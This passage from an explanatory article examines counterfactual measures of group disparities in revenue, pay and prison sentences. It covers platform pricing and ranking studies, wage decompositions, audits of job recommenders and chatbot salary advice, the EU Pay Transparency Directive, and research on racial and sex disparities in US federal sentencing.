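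Across all hosts, however, the gap grew after Airbnb introduced the tool. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to lower adoption by Black hosts, who were 41% less likely to use it. That explanation doesn't quite fit the published figures. If 20% of white hosts and 11.8% of Black hosts adopted the tool, the average gain would be $1.04 across all white hosts and $1.64 across all Black hosts, which would narrow the gap by $0.60. For the gap to widen, Black hosts would have to be more than 62% less likely to adopt. The 41% may compare otherwise similar hosts, in which case the overall difference in adoption could be larger, or the gap may have been growing among non-adopters for some other reason.

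The $12.16 isn't an estimate of ζ, because the researchers adjusted for the property and its location, which race may affect.

The tool's recommended prices did not depend on the host's race, so an audit of its prices would have found no direct effect of race. Black and white hosts still earned different revenue at the same prices. Zhang argues in INFORMS's *New Research Finds Algorithm Meant to Eliminate Racial Disparities in Airbnb Revenue* that if guests respond differently to Black and white hosts, a tool that ignores race may recommend the wrong price to both groups.

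A rule against using race can conflict with a limit on ζ for revenue, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a white host's chance of renting out a night falls steadily from 100% at a price of $0 to zero at $200. A Black host's chance reaches zero at $160, because some guests discriminate. The best price is $100 for white hosts and $80 for Black hosts, which brings in an average of $50 and $40 a night. Now suppose 80% of hosts are white and the tool has to charge the same for everyone. The best single price is about $95, at which white hosts earn $49.89 and Black hosts $38.55. Letting the tool use race would therefore raise both groups' revenue and cut the gap from $11.34 to $10. But the price would then depend directly on race, which Rotman says is illegal in the United States.

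### Male and female Uber drivers

Uber's fare formula did not use the driver's sex. In *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021) found that among more than a million Uber drivers in the United States, men earned about 7% more than women. They attributed the whole gap to men having more experience on the platform, working in more profitable places and driving faster.

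The direct part of the gap is therefore about zero. But if sex caused all the differences in experience, location and speed, and nothing else distinguished the men from the women, ζ for women would be the full 7%.

Whether that 7% matters depends on why the drivers differ. A preference for driving slowly seems a fair reason to complete fewer trips. Avoiding a profitable area because it is dangerous for women at night is harder to accept, even though Uber did not make it dangerous. The working paper gave preferences as the reason for differences in where people drive, while the published version refers to "preferences and constraints". An analyst might permit differences due to preferences but not those due to constraints.

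### When one seller's gain is another's loss

Both studies compare people who compete for the same customers. When Airbnb hosts who adopted the tool cut their prices, some of their extra bookings probably came from hosts who had not adopted it. Those hosts were also the comparison group, so their losses would make the tool look more profitable than it was. The standard assumptions for estimating ζ rule out this kind of interference.

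In the seller example, suppose buyers spend a fixed total, so that sellers earn an average of $1.45 a visit under any ranking. If the marketplace gives 1% of women the treatment that men receive under program 1, each of those women earns about $1.60 a visit, $0.30 more than before. If it gives every woman that treatment, all sellers are treated alike and each earns $1.45. Women gain only $0.15, and men lose $0.15. A small experiment would therefore overstate women's gain by a factor of two and miss men's loss.

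In *A Counterfactual Framework for Seller-Side A/B Testing on Marketplaces*, Ha-Thuc, Dutta and colleagues addressed this problem at Facebook Marketplace in 2020. They wanted to rank new sellers' items higher in the feed. In an ordinary test on 1% of sellers, the boosted items rise a long way because they compete mostly with unboosted items. Once every new seller gets the boost, the same items end up lower than they did in the test.

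They solve this by computing two complete rankings for every page, one with the boost for everyone and one without it. Items from sellers in the treatment group take their positions from the boosted ranking, and items from the control group take theirs from the ordinary ranking. These placements rarely conflict. If each group contains 1% of sellers, fewer than 1% of pages have items from both groups in the top ten.

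To check the method, Ha-Thuc and colleagues extended the boost to the other 98% of sellers midway through the experiment. The share of sellers who received at least one message a day was about 2.5% higher in the treatment group both before and after the change. The number of messages per seller was also consistent. Stronger boosts for new sellers significantly reduced the total number of messages.

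The method fixes an item's position but not the items around it. In a small test, a boosted item appears among the items buyers would normally see. After a full launch, it appears among other boosted items, which may be less appealing, so it could sell more in the same position. The consistent results suggest that this effect was small for messages at Facebook. It might be larger for revenue, because a buyer looking for a sofa can message several sellers but may buy from only one.

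Randomising buyers avoids some of these difficulties. Each buyer's pages come entirely from one program, so the trial shows how men's and women's sales would divide if that program ranked everything. Gao and Feng's problem is of this kind, because their trials are customer requests and the protected attribute is the customer's sex. But randomising buyers cannot show how each program affects whether sellers stay on the platform, since every seller deals with buyers from both.

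Competition also affects how much buyers lose when a marketplace guarantees sellers an audience. Earlier research had found that buyers could lose nothing. *Equity by Design?* (Seputis, Timans and Verma, 2026) explains this result with the example of a music service that has only ten artists and recommends one song to each of 1,000 listeners. Every artist can reach 100 listeners, and the service can usually find 100 who like that artist best. If the service recommends five songs to each listener instead, equal exposure means that every artist must reach 500 listeners, many of whom would prefer someone else.

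In experiments on three datasets, Seputis and colleagues found that full guarantees barely reduced the relevance of what buyers saw when each buyer got one recommendation, but reduced it by 15% to 25% when each got ten. Moderate guarantees sometimes improved simulated business results, because they moved attention away from sellers who already had plenty. The guarantees apply to each seller's exposure and not to a group's revenue, so the experiments don't measure the losses from a limit on ζ. They suggest that those losses depend on how strict the limit is, and that results from simplified markets can understate the losses from fairness.

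### Platforms that rank their own products

Some marketplaces, such as Amazon, sell their own products alongside those of other companies and decide the order in which customers see them. The European Union's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own products more favourably than similar products from third parties. In *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, Haupt uses counterfactual fairness to turn this rule into a definition. The protected attribute is whether the platform itself sells the product. Unlike race, this is something an experimenter could change, by listing the same product under another seller's name.

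The difficulty is the word "similar". A platform could ignore who the seller is, but customers may have good reasons to prefer the platform's own offer, such as more reliable delivery. Haupt therefore permits ownership to affect the ranking through one route only, a prediction of how likely customers are to click on or buy the product at each position. Write R for the product's position, Ŷ for these predictions and C for the competing offers. With S = 1 for the platform's own products, the condition is

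P(R = r | Ŷ, C, S = 1) = P(R = r | Ŷ, C, S = 0) for every position r

Two products with the same predicted appeal and the same competitors must therefore have the same chance of coming first. The condition includes C because a product's sales depend on what appears beside it. Like the definition of an ε-fair intervention, the condition applies in both directions, so it also forbids a platform to disfavour its own products. Haupt notes that a one-sided version would be enough to ban self-preferencing alone.

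A platform could evade the rule by exaggerating the predictions for its own products. Haupt therefore requires the predictions to be correct on average for each position, including positions where the platform would not normally put the product. The preferred check is to randomise the ranking for a tiny share of traffic, such as 0.01%. Features that closely track ownership, such as who ships the product, may affect the ranking only through the predictions. The platform must also show that a statistical test finds no departure from its declared rule, although such a test is easier to pass with less data. Haupt would apply the same definition to AI shopping agents, which could favour sellers that pay the company behind the agent or belong to it.

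The permitted route can still carry the effects of earlier favouritism. Suppose a platform has ranked its own memory stick first for years, and the stick has collected thousands of reviews as a result. Customers are now more likely to buy it, so the prediction is accurate and the stick may stay at the top. Randomising today's ranking would not reveal this problem, which also arises when job grades come from biased promotion.

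## Salary and hiring

Economists calculated what women would earn at men's rates of pay decades before researchers began testing algorithms for fairness. Their usual method, the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, is named after the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who published a version in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who each applied it to wages in 1973. It divides the observed pay gap into a part due to differences in characteristics, such as experience, and a part due to differences in how employers pay for those characteristics.

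### Men's rates and women's rates

Suppose a firm pays for experience, but at a different rate for each sex. In thousands of dollars a year,

men's pay = 30 + 2 × years

women's pay = 30 + 1 × years

The men average 10 years of experience and the women 6, so the men earn 50 on average, the women earn 36, and the gap is 14. If the firm paid the women by the men's formula, they would average 30 + 2 × 6 = 42. This figure splits the gap:

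50 − 36 = (50 − 42) + (42 − 36) = 8 + 6

Economists call the 8 explained because it comes from the men's four extra years of experience, each worth 2 at men's rates. They call the 6 unexplained. It arises because the firm pays women 1 less for each of their six years of experience.

An analyst could just as well start from the women's formula. Under it, the men would average 30 + 1 × 10 = 40, and

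50 − 36 = (40 − 36) + (50 − 40) = 4 + 10

Now only 4 is explained and 10 is unexplained, although nothing about the firm has changed. The unexplained part differs because paying women 1 less per year of experience adds up to 6 over the women's six years and 10 over the men's ten. Flachaire and Picard show that the other common formulas give mixtures of these two effects. For example, a formula halfway between the men's and the women's gives an unexplained part of 8, which is neither the 6 that the women lose nor the 10 that the men gain.

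The 42 is a counterfactual mean with experience held fixed. So if being men would not have changed the women's experience, the unexplained part at men's rates is ζ for the women. The unexplained part at women's rates is minus ζ for the men.

Interpreting either number causally requires overlap, no unmeasured confounding and, as Fogel and Modenesi point out in *Detailed Gender Wage Gap Decompositions* (2024), a pay formula with the right shape. Even if all three conditions hold, the 6 is the whole effect of sex only if sex does not affect experience, and the payroll alone may not show whether it does. If the women have fewer years of experience because the firm used to hire few women, experience is a confounder and ζ is 6. If they have fewer because managers push out new mothers, experience is a mediator and the 6 is only the direct effect. In the extreme case where sex caused the entire difference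 in experience, ζ would be 14.

Unrecorded differences in the work itself are another problem. Fogel and Modenesi mention Claudia Goldin's finding that male lawyers earn much more than female lawyers largely because they are more likely to work long, inflexible hours. A decomposition that recorded only occupation would count that gap as unequal pay for the same work.

Fogel and Modenesi infer skills from job histories. People who have worked in the same job probably have similar skills, and jobs that employ the same people probably involve similar tasks. They used these links to group workers and jobs in Rio de Janeiro, correcting for the tendency of equally skilled men and women to end up in different jobs. They then compared men and women within the groups. Men earned 16.7% more than women on average, and almost the whole gap was between men and women with similar skills doing similar tasks.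 This is good evidence against the idea that women there earn less because they have less valuable skills. The analysis leaves out discriminatory hiring and unequal chances to acquire skills, so it doesn't estimate the full effect of sex on pay.

### When the choice of rates reverses the conclusion

Both calculations show that women are underpaid at the firm above, but they can also give opposite results. If the women's formula were instead 38 + 1 × years, the women would average 44 and the gap would be 6. At men's rates, the women would average 42, so the unexplained part would be −2, as if the firm favoured women. At women's rates, the men would average 48 instead of 50, so the unexplained part would be 2, as if the firm favoured men.

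Both figures are right because the two formulas give the same salary at eight years of experience, and the average woman has less experience than that while the average man has more. Each group would lose 2 on average if the firm paid it by the other group's formula.

Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for such reversals in real data. They began with the difference between men's and women's death rates in intensive care. They drew 139 overlapping subsets of patients, split the difference in each subset into two parts using both men's and women's rates, and repeated this with five kinds of statistical model. The table shows how many subsets had a reversal in either part, with the number significant at the 5% level in brackets.

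| Model | Either part reverses | Unexplained part reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 (2) | 17 (0) |
| Logistic regression | 29 (2) | 21 (0) |
| Neural network | 62 (17) | 49 (6) |
| XGBoost, which combines decision trees | 62 (10) | 47 (1) |
| TabPFN, a large pretrained model | 76 (19) | 56 (0) |

More flexible models produced more reversals, so better machine learning does not remove the problem. But the counts exaggerate how often the data clearly support opposite conclusions, because a reversal counts as significant even if only one of the two estimates differs significantly from zero. In the paper's main example, differences in the patients' condition raise men's death rate by 2.1 percentage points when calculated using women's rates, and lower it by 0.7 points when calculated using men's rates. The second estimate has a standard error of 1.1 points, so the true figure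 could easily be positive too. Also, 100 of the 139 subsets are random samples of the same patients.

Using 2016 census data on full-time American workers, Quintero and colleagues compared the logarithm of income by sex, race or birthplace within single states and industries. With linear regression, 35 of 217 comparisons had a reversal, 11 of them significant at the 5% level. Most of the reversals were in the explained part. The unexplained part, which corresponds to ζ, reversed in 11 comparisons, three of them significant.

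Quintero and colleagues also prove that if every combination of coefficients were equally likely, the explained part would reverse half the time. In real data, some combinations are more likely than others. The unexplained part cannot reverse if the group with higher starting pay also gains more from its experience and other characteristics. That condition held in 182 of the 400 comparisons they checked across income and health insurance.

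They recommend always reporting the results at both groups' rates. Gao and Feng's fairness condition already requires both, because it applies the threshold ε in both directions. With ε at 8, the first firm passes at the women's rates, where the result is 6, but fails at the men's rates, where it is 10, so it can't pass by choosing the smaller result. Averaging the two results would be worse than reporting both, because opposite differences can cancel, as they do at the firm with the crossed formulas, where −2 and 2 average to zero.

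The condition ignores signs, so that firm fails it in both directions when ε is 1, even though neither sex would gain on average by switching to the other's formula.

### Which jobs an algorithm recommends

Algorithms can affect pay before anyone applies for a job. Bied, Gaillac and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in job recommendations*, used the Oaxaca formula to motivate their audit of a system built with the French public employment service. The system learns from past hires to match job seekers with advertisements, and it does not receive their gender. (The service was not using it to issue recommendations.)

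Among 358,682 people registered in one week, women's top recommended job paid 2.3% less than men's. Bied and colleagues then dropped anyone whose gender was easy to predict from their file, which left about two thirds of the people and a gap of 1.6%. Holding qualifications and search criteria fixed reduced the gap to 0.4%.

The search criteria include the wage a person hopes to earn. If women ask for less because they expect employers to pay them less, holding the desired wage fixed leaves out part of the effect of sex. The 0.4% figure is also a single coefficient for everyone, so it gives extra weight to kinds of job seeker with similar numbers of men and women.

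Bied and colleagues found no evidence that the system makes existing inequality worse. Among people who later found work, women's actual jobs paid 1.0% less than those of comparable men, while the gap in the system's recommendations to the same people was 0.5%. Women also applied for lower-paid jobs than men did, and the gap was about the same as in the recommendations. This is somewhat reassuring, but past hiring is a low standard for a system that learned from it. Applications are also an imperfect guide to what people want because, as Zhang and Kuhn (2025) point out in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, when job boards show men and women different jobs, their preferences can appear to differ.

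Zhang and Kuhn tested China's four largest job boards by creating pairs of profiles that differed only in declared gender and a matching name. The jobs recommended to the female profiles paid 0.2% less, called for 0.9% less experience, and were more likely to call for patience or mention appearance. The gaps appeared before the profiles had any activity, so the boards' algorithms must have been using gender directly, which Chinese law permits. The pay gap is small partly because 87.6% of the advertisements were the same for both profiles in a pair. Among the rest, the gap must have been about 1.6%.

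The experiment isolates the effect of declared gender, but because each pair was looking for the same kind of job in the same city, it leaves out any effect of sex on which occupations people look for. That effect could matter much more, since the gap in the French figures was several times as large before the adjustment for search criteria.

Removing gender from the recommendations makes them slightly less accurate, at least by the usual measure. Bied and colleagues retrained their system while a second network predicted each person's gender from the system's internal representation, and they penalised the system whenever the predictions were good. At the strongest setting, the unadjusted wage gap among people who found work fell from 1.2% to 0.1% in their French data, though some differences in hours, contracts and occupations remained. The share of people whose eventual job was among the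 system's top 20 recommendations fell by 1.8 percentage points for women and 1.3 for men. But this measure counts a recommendation as a failure if the person was hired elsewhere, even if the recommended job paid better and the employer would have hired her. In *Closing the Gender Wage Gap*, Rus, Luppes and colleagues (2022) used a similar technique on 900,000 résumés and 12 million vacancies, and report that the wage gap in recommendations disappeared.

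### Salary advice from chatbots

People now ask chatbots how much to request in a salary negotiation. Researchers can audit the answers by sending the same question many times and changing only the applicant's name or stated sex. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) sent 395,200 questions to four versions of ChatGPT released in 2023 and 2024. Each question asked for an opening offer in dollars for a recent graduate whom Google was about to hire. They varied the graduate's pronouns, university and subject, and whether the question came from the graduate or the employer.

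In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) tested newer models. They began with 6,000 open-ended questions that stated the person's gender, then sent four models 80,000 questions that indicated gender only through first names and pronouns. The table gives the average salary recommended for men minus the average for women.

| Question | Models | Men minus women |
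|---|---|---|
| Graduate asks, giving pronouns | Four ChatGPT versions | $783 to $1,324 |
| Employer asks, using pronouns | The same four | −$551 to $331 |
| Professional asks, stating gender | Pooled result of the first 2026 experiment | $2,408 |
| Name and pronouns only | Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $1,594 to $15,915 |

In the last row, Llama has the lowest figure and Claude the highest. The average over the four models is $5,820, but it would be about $2,500 without Claude. Born and colleagues sensibly put more weight on the separate results. If the fairness threshold were $2,000, the estimates for Llama and all four ChatGPT versions would fall within it, but Claude's would be far outside.

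When the employer asked, Geiger and colleagues found no significant difference between "he" and "she", but their test was unusually strict. Two of the four versions recommended higher offers for women, with corrected p-values of about 0.005 and 0.006, which most researchers would call significant. Both differences were small compared with the effect of the graduate's subject. On average, the models recommended about $18,500 more for computer science than for history.

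The wording can also affect the recommended salary, apart from the gender it indicates. One ChatGPT version recommended $3,118 more for a graduate who gave "he" pronouns than for one who gave none, and $2,335 more for one who gave "she" pronouns, so most of the increase came from mentioning pronouns at all.

Other audits disagree about who benefits:

- **Salary advice by persona.** Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked four models what a specialist in Denver should request, varying the person's sex, ethnicity or migrant status. Of 400 comparisons, 111 were significant, where chance alone would produce about 20. In many of them, the advice for women was substantially lower.
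- **Pay set by a hiring manager.** In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), most models rated women as more hireable than men but recommended paying them less. GPT-4 and Gemini were exceptions on pay.
- **Hiring alone.** *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on paired résumés. Only one favoured white-sounding names, and it also favoured men. Models that favoured Black-sounding names tended to favour women.
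- **Conflicting results on names.** *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews earlier audits. One used 750,000 prompts and found that hiring and salary recommendations favoured white female-sounding names. In another, by Vohra and Ravikiran, none of 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage was significant after correction. Asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them mattered about as much as the applicants' names.

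Some of this disagreement comes from counting significant results. Sorokovikova and colleagues propose the number of significant pairs as a measure of bias, but that number would rise if they repeated each question more often. The audits fairly consistently find that chatbots advise women to ask for less than men, but their findings on whom the models would hire and what they would offer are much less consistent.

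An audit of this kind holds everything in the question except sex fixed and measures ζ for the advice. It averages over applicants the researchers invented, so real women with other occupations could see a larger or smaller difference. Comparing only salary targets also misses differences in the rest of the advice. The models Born and colleagues tested prioritized remote work and parental leave more for women, and stock options and relocation assistance more for men.

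Nobody knows yet how much the advice changes what people earn. Geiger and colleagues note that women often negotiate less aggressively because employers penalise women who push harder. If so, a lower request might sometimes be the better strategy for a woman, just as a lower price might be better for an Airbnb host who faces discrimination. Nothing in these audits suggests that this explains the models' lower figures for women, and a gap of $15,915 would need a strong justification.

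### Salaries exist only for people with jobs

A salary exists only for someone an employer has hired, and sex may affect who is hired. This is a problem for payroll data, but these audits avoid it.

Suppose 100 women and 100 equally qualified men apply to a firm. The firm hires 60 men and pays 20 of them $50,000, 20 of them $60,000 and 20 of them $70,000, for an average of $60,000. It hires 40 women and pays them an average of $58,000, so the women it hires earn $2,000 less on average than the men it hires.

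If there is no confounding, 60 of the women would have been hired had they been men. If these include the 40 whom the firm did hire, what those 40 would have earned as men depends on which jobs the other 20 would have taken. If the other 20 would have taken the lowest-paid jobs, the 40 would have averaged $65,000, and ζ for the women on the payroll is $7,000. If the other 20 would have taken the highest-paid jobs, the 40 would have averaged $55,000, and ζ is −$3,000. The salaries can't narrow this range. If the firm sets a higher bar for women, a figure near $7,000 is more plausible, because the women who cleared it would be stronger than the average man there.

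Averaging the firm's pay over all applicants, with rejected applicants counted as zero, avoids the problem. The women then average $23,200 and the men $36,000, so ζ is $12,800 per applicant. If $7,000 is the right figure for the women on the payroll, lower pay accounts for $2,800 of this and lost jobs for the other $10,000. Most rejected applicants earn something elsewhere, however, so ζ describes what this firm pays applicants, not their total income.

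Zhang and Kuhn mention a similar difficulty in studies of reoffending, where researchers see the outcome only for offenders who got parole. But their own outcome, a list of recommended jobs, exists for every profile, as does salary advice.

Even when an algorithm doesn't set pay, the average wage of the jobs it selects people for can be misleading. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) asked language models whether to call back a man or a woman for real job postings. When Llama-3.1 chose women, the posted wages were about 3% lower than when it chose men. The difference vanished after adjusting for job characteristics, especially whether the job was full-time. That doesn't show the model is fair, because steering women into part-time jobs also lowers their pay. Another model, Ministral, would look favorable to women if judged only by average wages, since the jobs it chose them for paid about 22%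 more, but it appears to have chosen women very rarely.

### The European Union's 5% test

The European Union's Pay Transparency Directive, adopted in 2023, sets a numerical threshold for average pay. Under its Article 10, an employer that has to report on pay must carry out a joint assessment with workers' representatives if three things are true:

1. Men's and women's average pay differs by at least 5% in some category of workers.
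2. The employer has not justified the difference by objective, gender-neutral criteria.
3. The employer has not remedied it within six months of reporting.

A category consists of people who do the same work or work of equal value, and the directive expresses the gap as a percentage of men's average pay. The test therefore starts with an observed gap and requires no causal model. Characteristics such as experience matter only if the employer cites them to justify the gap.

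At the firm that pays men 30 + 2 × years, the gap of 14 is 28% of men's average pay if everyone is in one category. Using men's rates, the employer might argue that experience justifies 8 of the 14, which leaves a gap of 12%. At women's rates, experience justifies only 4, which leaves 20%. The directive prescribes no formula, so an employer has a reason to prefer men's rates.

Comparing pay within categories also leaves out any effect of sex on which category a person is in. Take the firm with job grades described earlier, where being a man raises an employee's grade by one and each grade is worth $8,000. Suppose it now pays men $2,500 more than women in the same grade, and treats grades as categories. The gap is 4.4% in grade 3 and 3.9% in grade 4, the only grades with both sexes, so the firm is under the 5% threshold and passes. But its women would earn $10,500 more on average if they were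 men, which is 16% of men's average pay. The firm would have to report its overall gap, but the threshold doesn't apply to that figure.

Small categories can fail by chance. If ten men and ten women do the same work, and individual salaries vary with a standard deviation of 15% for reasons unrelated to sex, the men's and women's average salaries will differ by 5% or more nearly half the time. It is therefore sensible to ask the employer to explain a gap before requiring an assessment.

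According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the directive also requires employers to tell applicants the starting pay or pay range early enough for an informed negotiation, and bans employers from asking what applicants earned before. The ban removes one way that earlier discrimination can affect a new salary. A published range may also make applicants less dependent on a chatbot's guess.

Most member states missed the deadline of 7 June 2026 for turning the directive into national law. Only Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia met it, according to Trusaic's *EU Pay Transparency Directive*, a tracker last updated in November. *EU Pay Transparency* (2026), from the legal alliance L&E Global, reported in July that Greece had since finished. Croatia was still consulting on a draft until 2 December, according to Deloitte. Employers with at least 150 workers must file their first reports under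 the directive by 7 June 2027, and those with 100 to 149 have until 2031.

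## Time served in criminal justice

Besides revenue and salary, Gao and Feng mention time served in prison as an outcome that their limit could apply to. Courts don't imprison everyone they convict, so prison terms, like salaries, exist for only some of the people in a dataset. But a person who stays out of prison has served zero months, so the missing values are known and the average should include them as zeros.

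### Sentences, time served and detention before trial

The time a person serves can differ from the sentence a judge imposes. In the US federal system, which abolished parole in 1987, the two are close. *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences* (Rehavi and Starr, 2014) explains that well-behaved prisoners with sentences of more than a year earned 54 days off for every 365 days they served, so they served about 87% of their sentences. Prisoners with sentences of a year or less earned no time off. Someone sentenced to 13 months could therefore leave after about 11.3 months, sooner than someone sentenced to 12 months.

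If everyone serves 87% of their sentence, ζ for time served is 87% of ζ for the sentence. This shortcut fails if prison staff punish one group more often by taking away days off their sentences, or if a parole board releases one group earlier, because two groups with equal sentences could then serve different amounts of time.

Detention before trial is a third quantity. If someone spends five months in jail because they can't afford bail, and prosecutors then drop the case, the sentence is zero but the person has lost five months. If the court instead convicts them and counts the five months towards a 12-month sentence, adding the detention to the sentence would count those months twice. Total days in custody would be the best outcome for measuring lost liberty, but the studies below all measure sentences.

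### Zeros

Suppose courts convict 100 people in each of two groups. They imprison 60 people in group 1 for an average of 30 months, and 80 people in group 2 for an average of 27. Per convicted person, the averages are

group 1: 0.6 × 30 = 18 months

group 2: 0.8 × 27 = 21.6 months

Group 2 serves 3.6 months more per convicted person, although it seems better treated by three months when only prisoners are compared. If the groups are otherwise alike, ζ for group 2 is 18 − 21.6 = −3.6 months.

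The two comparisons disagree, possibly because the extra 20 prisoners in group 2 have milder cases. If 60 of group 2's prisoners serve 30 months, as group 1's do, and the other 20 serve 18 months, the average for all 80 is 27 months. In that case nobody in group 2 has gained anything, and 20 people have gone to prison who would have stayed out if they had belonged to group 1.

The same reversal appears in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2023 Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing*, the agency's latest report on the subject. It covers more than 300,000 people sentenced in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. Hispanic women's sentences were 27.8% longer than white women's overall, but 5.9% shorter among those sentenced to prison.

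| Compared with white people of the same sex | All sentences | Prison sentences only | Likelihood of probation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 13.4% longer | 4.7% longer | 23.4% lower |
| Hispanic men | 11.2% longer | 1.9% longer | 26.6% lower |
| Hispanic women | 27.8% longer | 5.9% shorter | 29.7% lower |

However, the figures for all sentences can't be differences in average months. For the other two figures in the first row to produce a 13.4% difference in the average, about 26% of white men would have had to get probation, but only 6% of the people in the data avoided prison. Taking logarithms of sentence lengths, with a small number in place of each zero, could produce percentages this large.

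In a logarithmic model of sentence length, the small minimum term chosen for handling non-prison sentences can greatly change the result. Starr (2012), in *Estimating Gender Disparities in Federal Criminal Cases*, fitted such a model to federal sentences, counting anything other than prison as less than the minimum. Men's sentences were 128% longer than comparable women's when the minimum was half a day, and 72% longer when it was one month. Starr prefers to count non-prison sentences as zero and compare averages in months, which avoids the problem.

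### Life terms and people still in prison

A life sentence has no fixed number of months, so Starr counted each one as 540 months, based on life expectancy. If courts give life sentences to 2% of group 1 and 3% of group 2, every 100 months added to the assumed length raises group 2's average sentence by one month relative to group 1's. Using a single length for everyone can also mislead if the groups differ in age, because a 20-year-old usually serves more months of a life sentence than a 60-year-old. In Rehavi and Starr's data, the Black men averaged 32 years old and the white men 39.

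Another approach is to cap long sentences. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in the *Online Appendix* to a study of Virginia's courts, checked some results by counting every sentence above 84 months as 84. A cap stops a few very long sentences from dominating the average. It also hides any discrimination that lengthens a sentence from, say, 10 years to 20, because both count as 84 months.

Studies of time served also have to account for people who are still in prison when the data end. Suppose three people enter prison on the same day to serve 12, 24 and 120 months, and the data end after 36. The true average is 52 months. Dropping the person who is still in prison gives 18, and counting only the months served so far gives 24. Both methods underestimate the average by more for a group with more long sentences, so they can hide a disadvantage. The 24 is correct as the average time served within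 the first three years, and an analyst could compare groups on that measure, but it would count a 10-year sentence the same as a three-year one. Using sentence length as the outcome instead avoids having to wait for everyone to be released.

### How arrests and charges can hide discrimination

Before a judge sentences anyone, police have decided whom to stop and arrest, and prosecutors have decided which charges to bring. These decisions affect who appears in court records and what information those records contain about them.

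Decisions about whom to arrest can distort comparisons of time served. Suppose 100 people in each group carry drugs, 20 of them a large amount and 80 a small amount. Police arrest everyone with a large amount, plus 20 people from group 2 with a small amount. Courts give 24 months for a large amount and two months for a small one. Group 1's arrestees then average 24 months and group 2's average 13, so group 2 appears in court records to be treated more leniently. But averaged over everyone who carried drugs, group 2 serves 5.2 months and group 1 serves 4.8. The court records leave out the people in group 1 whom the police didn't arrest, just as the New York data on police stops left out people who were never stopped.

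Now suppose that police arrest both groups alike, for the same conduct. Prosecutors can choose between a charge that leads to 20 months and one with a mandatory minimum of 60, which means that the judge cannot impose less. They bring the more serious charge against 10% of group 1 and 20% of group 2:

group 1: 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20 = 24 months

group 2: 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 28 months

ζ for group 2 is −4 months. But people with the same charge get the same sentence, so an analyst who controls for the charge will find no difference at all. The charge is a mediator, and in this example all of the discrimination passes through it.

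Prosecutors can often choose how to charge the same conduct. Rehavi and Starr give the example of a defendant who went to a burglary with a gun in the car. The prosecutor can seek an additional five years for carrying a gun during a violent crime, or "swallow the gun" and charge only the burglary. The facts that judges rely on are also partly negotiable, because the two sides often agree on them in a plea deal.

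Much of the research on sentencing controls for the results of charging, plea bargaining and fact-finding. Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, object that this leaves out any disparity those decisions create. In *Federal Criminal Sentencing*, an analysis of more than half a million federal sentences from 2006 to 2020, Black defendants' sentences averaged about 19 months longer. Demographic factors and elements of the sentencing guidelines, which recommend a range based on the offence and the defendant's criminal record, accounted for nearly 17 of those months. Some of the 17 may come from biased charges, so the remaining two months are a poor measure of total discrimination.

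The Sentencing Commission's percentages have a similar limitation. They adjust for the available personal and offence characteristics, but the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2023) acknowledged when announcing the report that it lacked data on decisions by police and prosecutors. At best, its figures approximate the direct effect of race at sentencing rather than ζ.

### Following federal cases from arrest

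Rehavi and Starr linked records from the US Marshals, federal prosecutors, the courts and the Sentencing Commission to compare men who were similar at arrest. Their main sample was 36,659 Black and white male citizens whose cases reached federal prosecutors in fiscal years 2006 to 2008. It covered violent, property, weapons and regulatory offences, but not drug offences. In the analysis below, men who were not charged, not convicted or not sent to prison count as zero months.

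| What the comparison holds fixed | Black men's additional months |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.8 |
| Arrest offence and whether the case had several suspects | 14.5 |
| Also criminal history | 9.6 |
| Also age, education and court district | 6.9 |
| Also whether the first charges carried a mandatory minimum | 3.8 |

The 6.9 months is the unexplained difference that arises after arrest. At 87%, it comes to about six months served. Charging seems to account for much of it: 7.5% of white men faced a charge with a mandatory minimum, compared with an estimated 12.4% of comparable Black men. When Rehavi and Starr controlled for the Commission's more accurate record of mandatory minimums at sentencing, the difference fell to 1.3 months and was no longer statistically significant, which on its own might have suggested that race hardly mattered.

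The charges could still reflect differences in conduct that the arrest codes miss. For the cases with written descriptions from the arresting officers, Rehavi and Starr added details such as guns, drugs and child victims, and the unexplained difference barely changed. This makes it less likely that unrecorded differences in conduct explain the result, but doesn't rule it out. Police bias could also make the estimate too small. If officers record a more serious offence when the suspect is Black, the comparison matches him with a white man who did something worse.

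The counterfactual is the sentence Black arrestees would have received if the justice system had treated them as white from the moment of arrest. For this counterfactual, −6.9 months approximates ζ. It is only an approximation because the regression gives one figure for everyone instead of averaging over the Black men. The estimate also leaves out any effect of race on who gets arrested, their criminal history or the district where they live, which Rehavi and Starr say is structural inequality they exclude. For example, Black arrestees were more likely to live in districts with longer sentences, but the comparison holds district fixed, so it doesn't count the resulting difference in sentences.

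One study found an unexplained racial difference in sentence length but not in the chance of going to prison. The Sentencing Commission later found nearly the opposite, with most of the difference coming from the choice between prison and probation. The two studies cover different years and kinds of case and control for different factors, so they don't necessarily conflict.

### Men and women in federal courts

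Starr's study of men and women comes closer to ζ. It covers federal property, fraud, drug, regulatory and violent cases sentenced between fiscal years 2001 and 2009. Starr reweighted the men to resemble the women in arrest offence, criminal history, race, age, education, citizenship and whether the case had several defendants. The reweighted men's average sentence estimates the average the women would have received if courts and prosecutors had treated them as men. Reweighting the women to resemble the men gives the counterfactual mean for the men.

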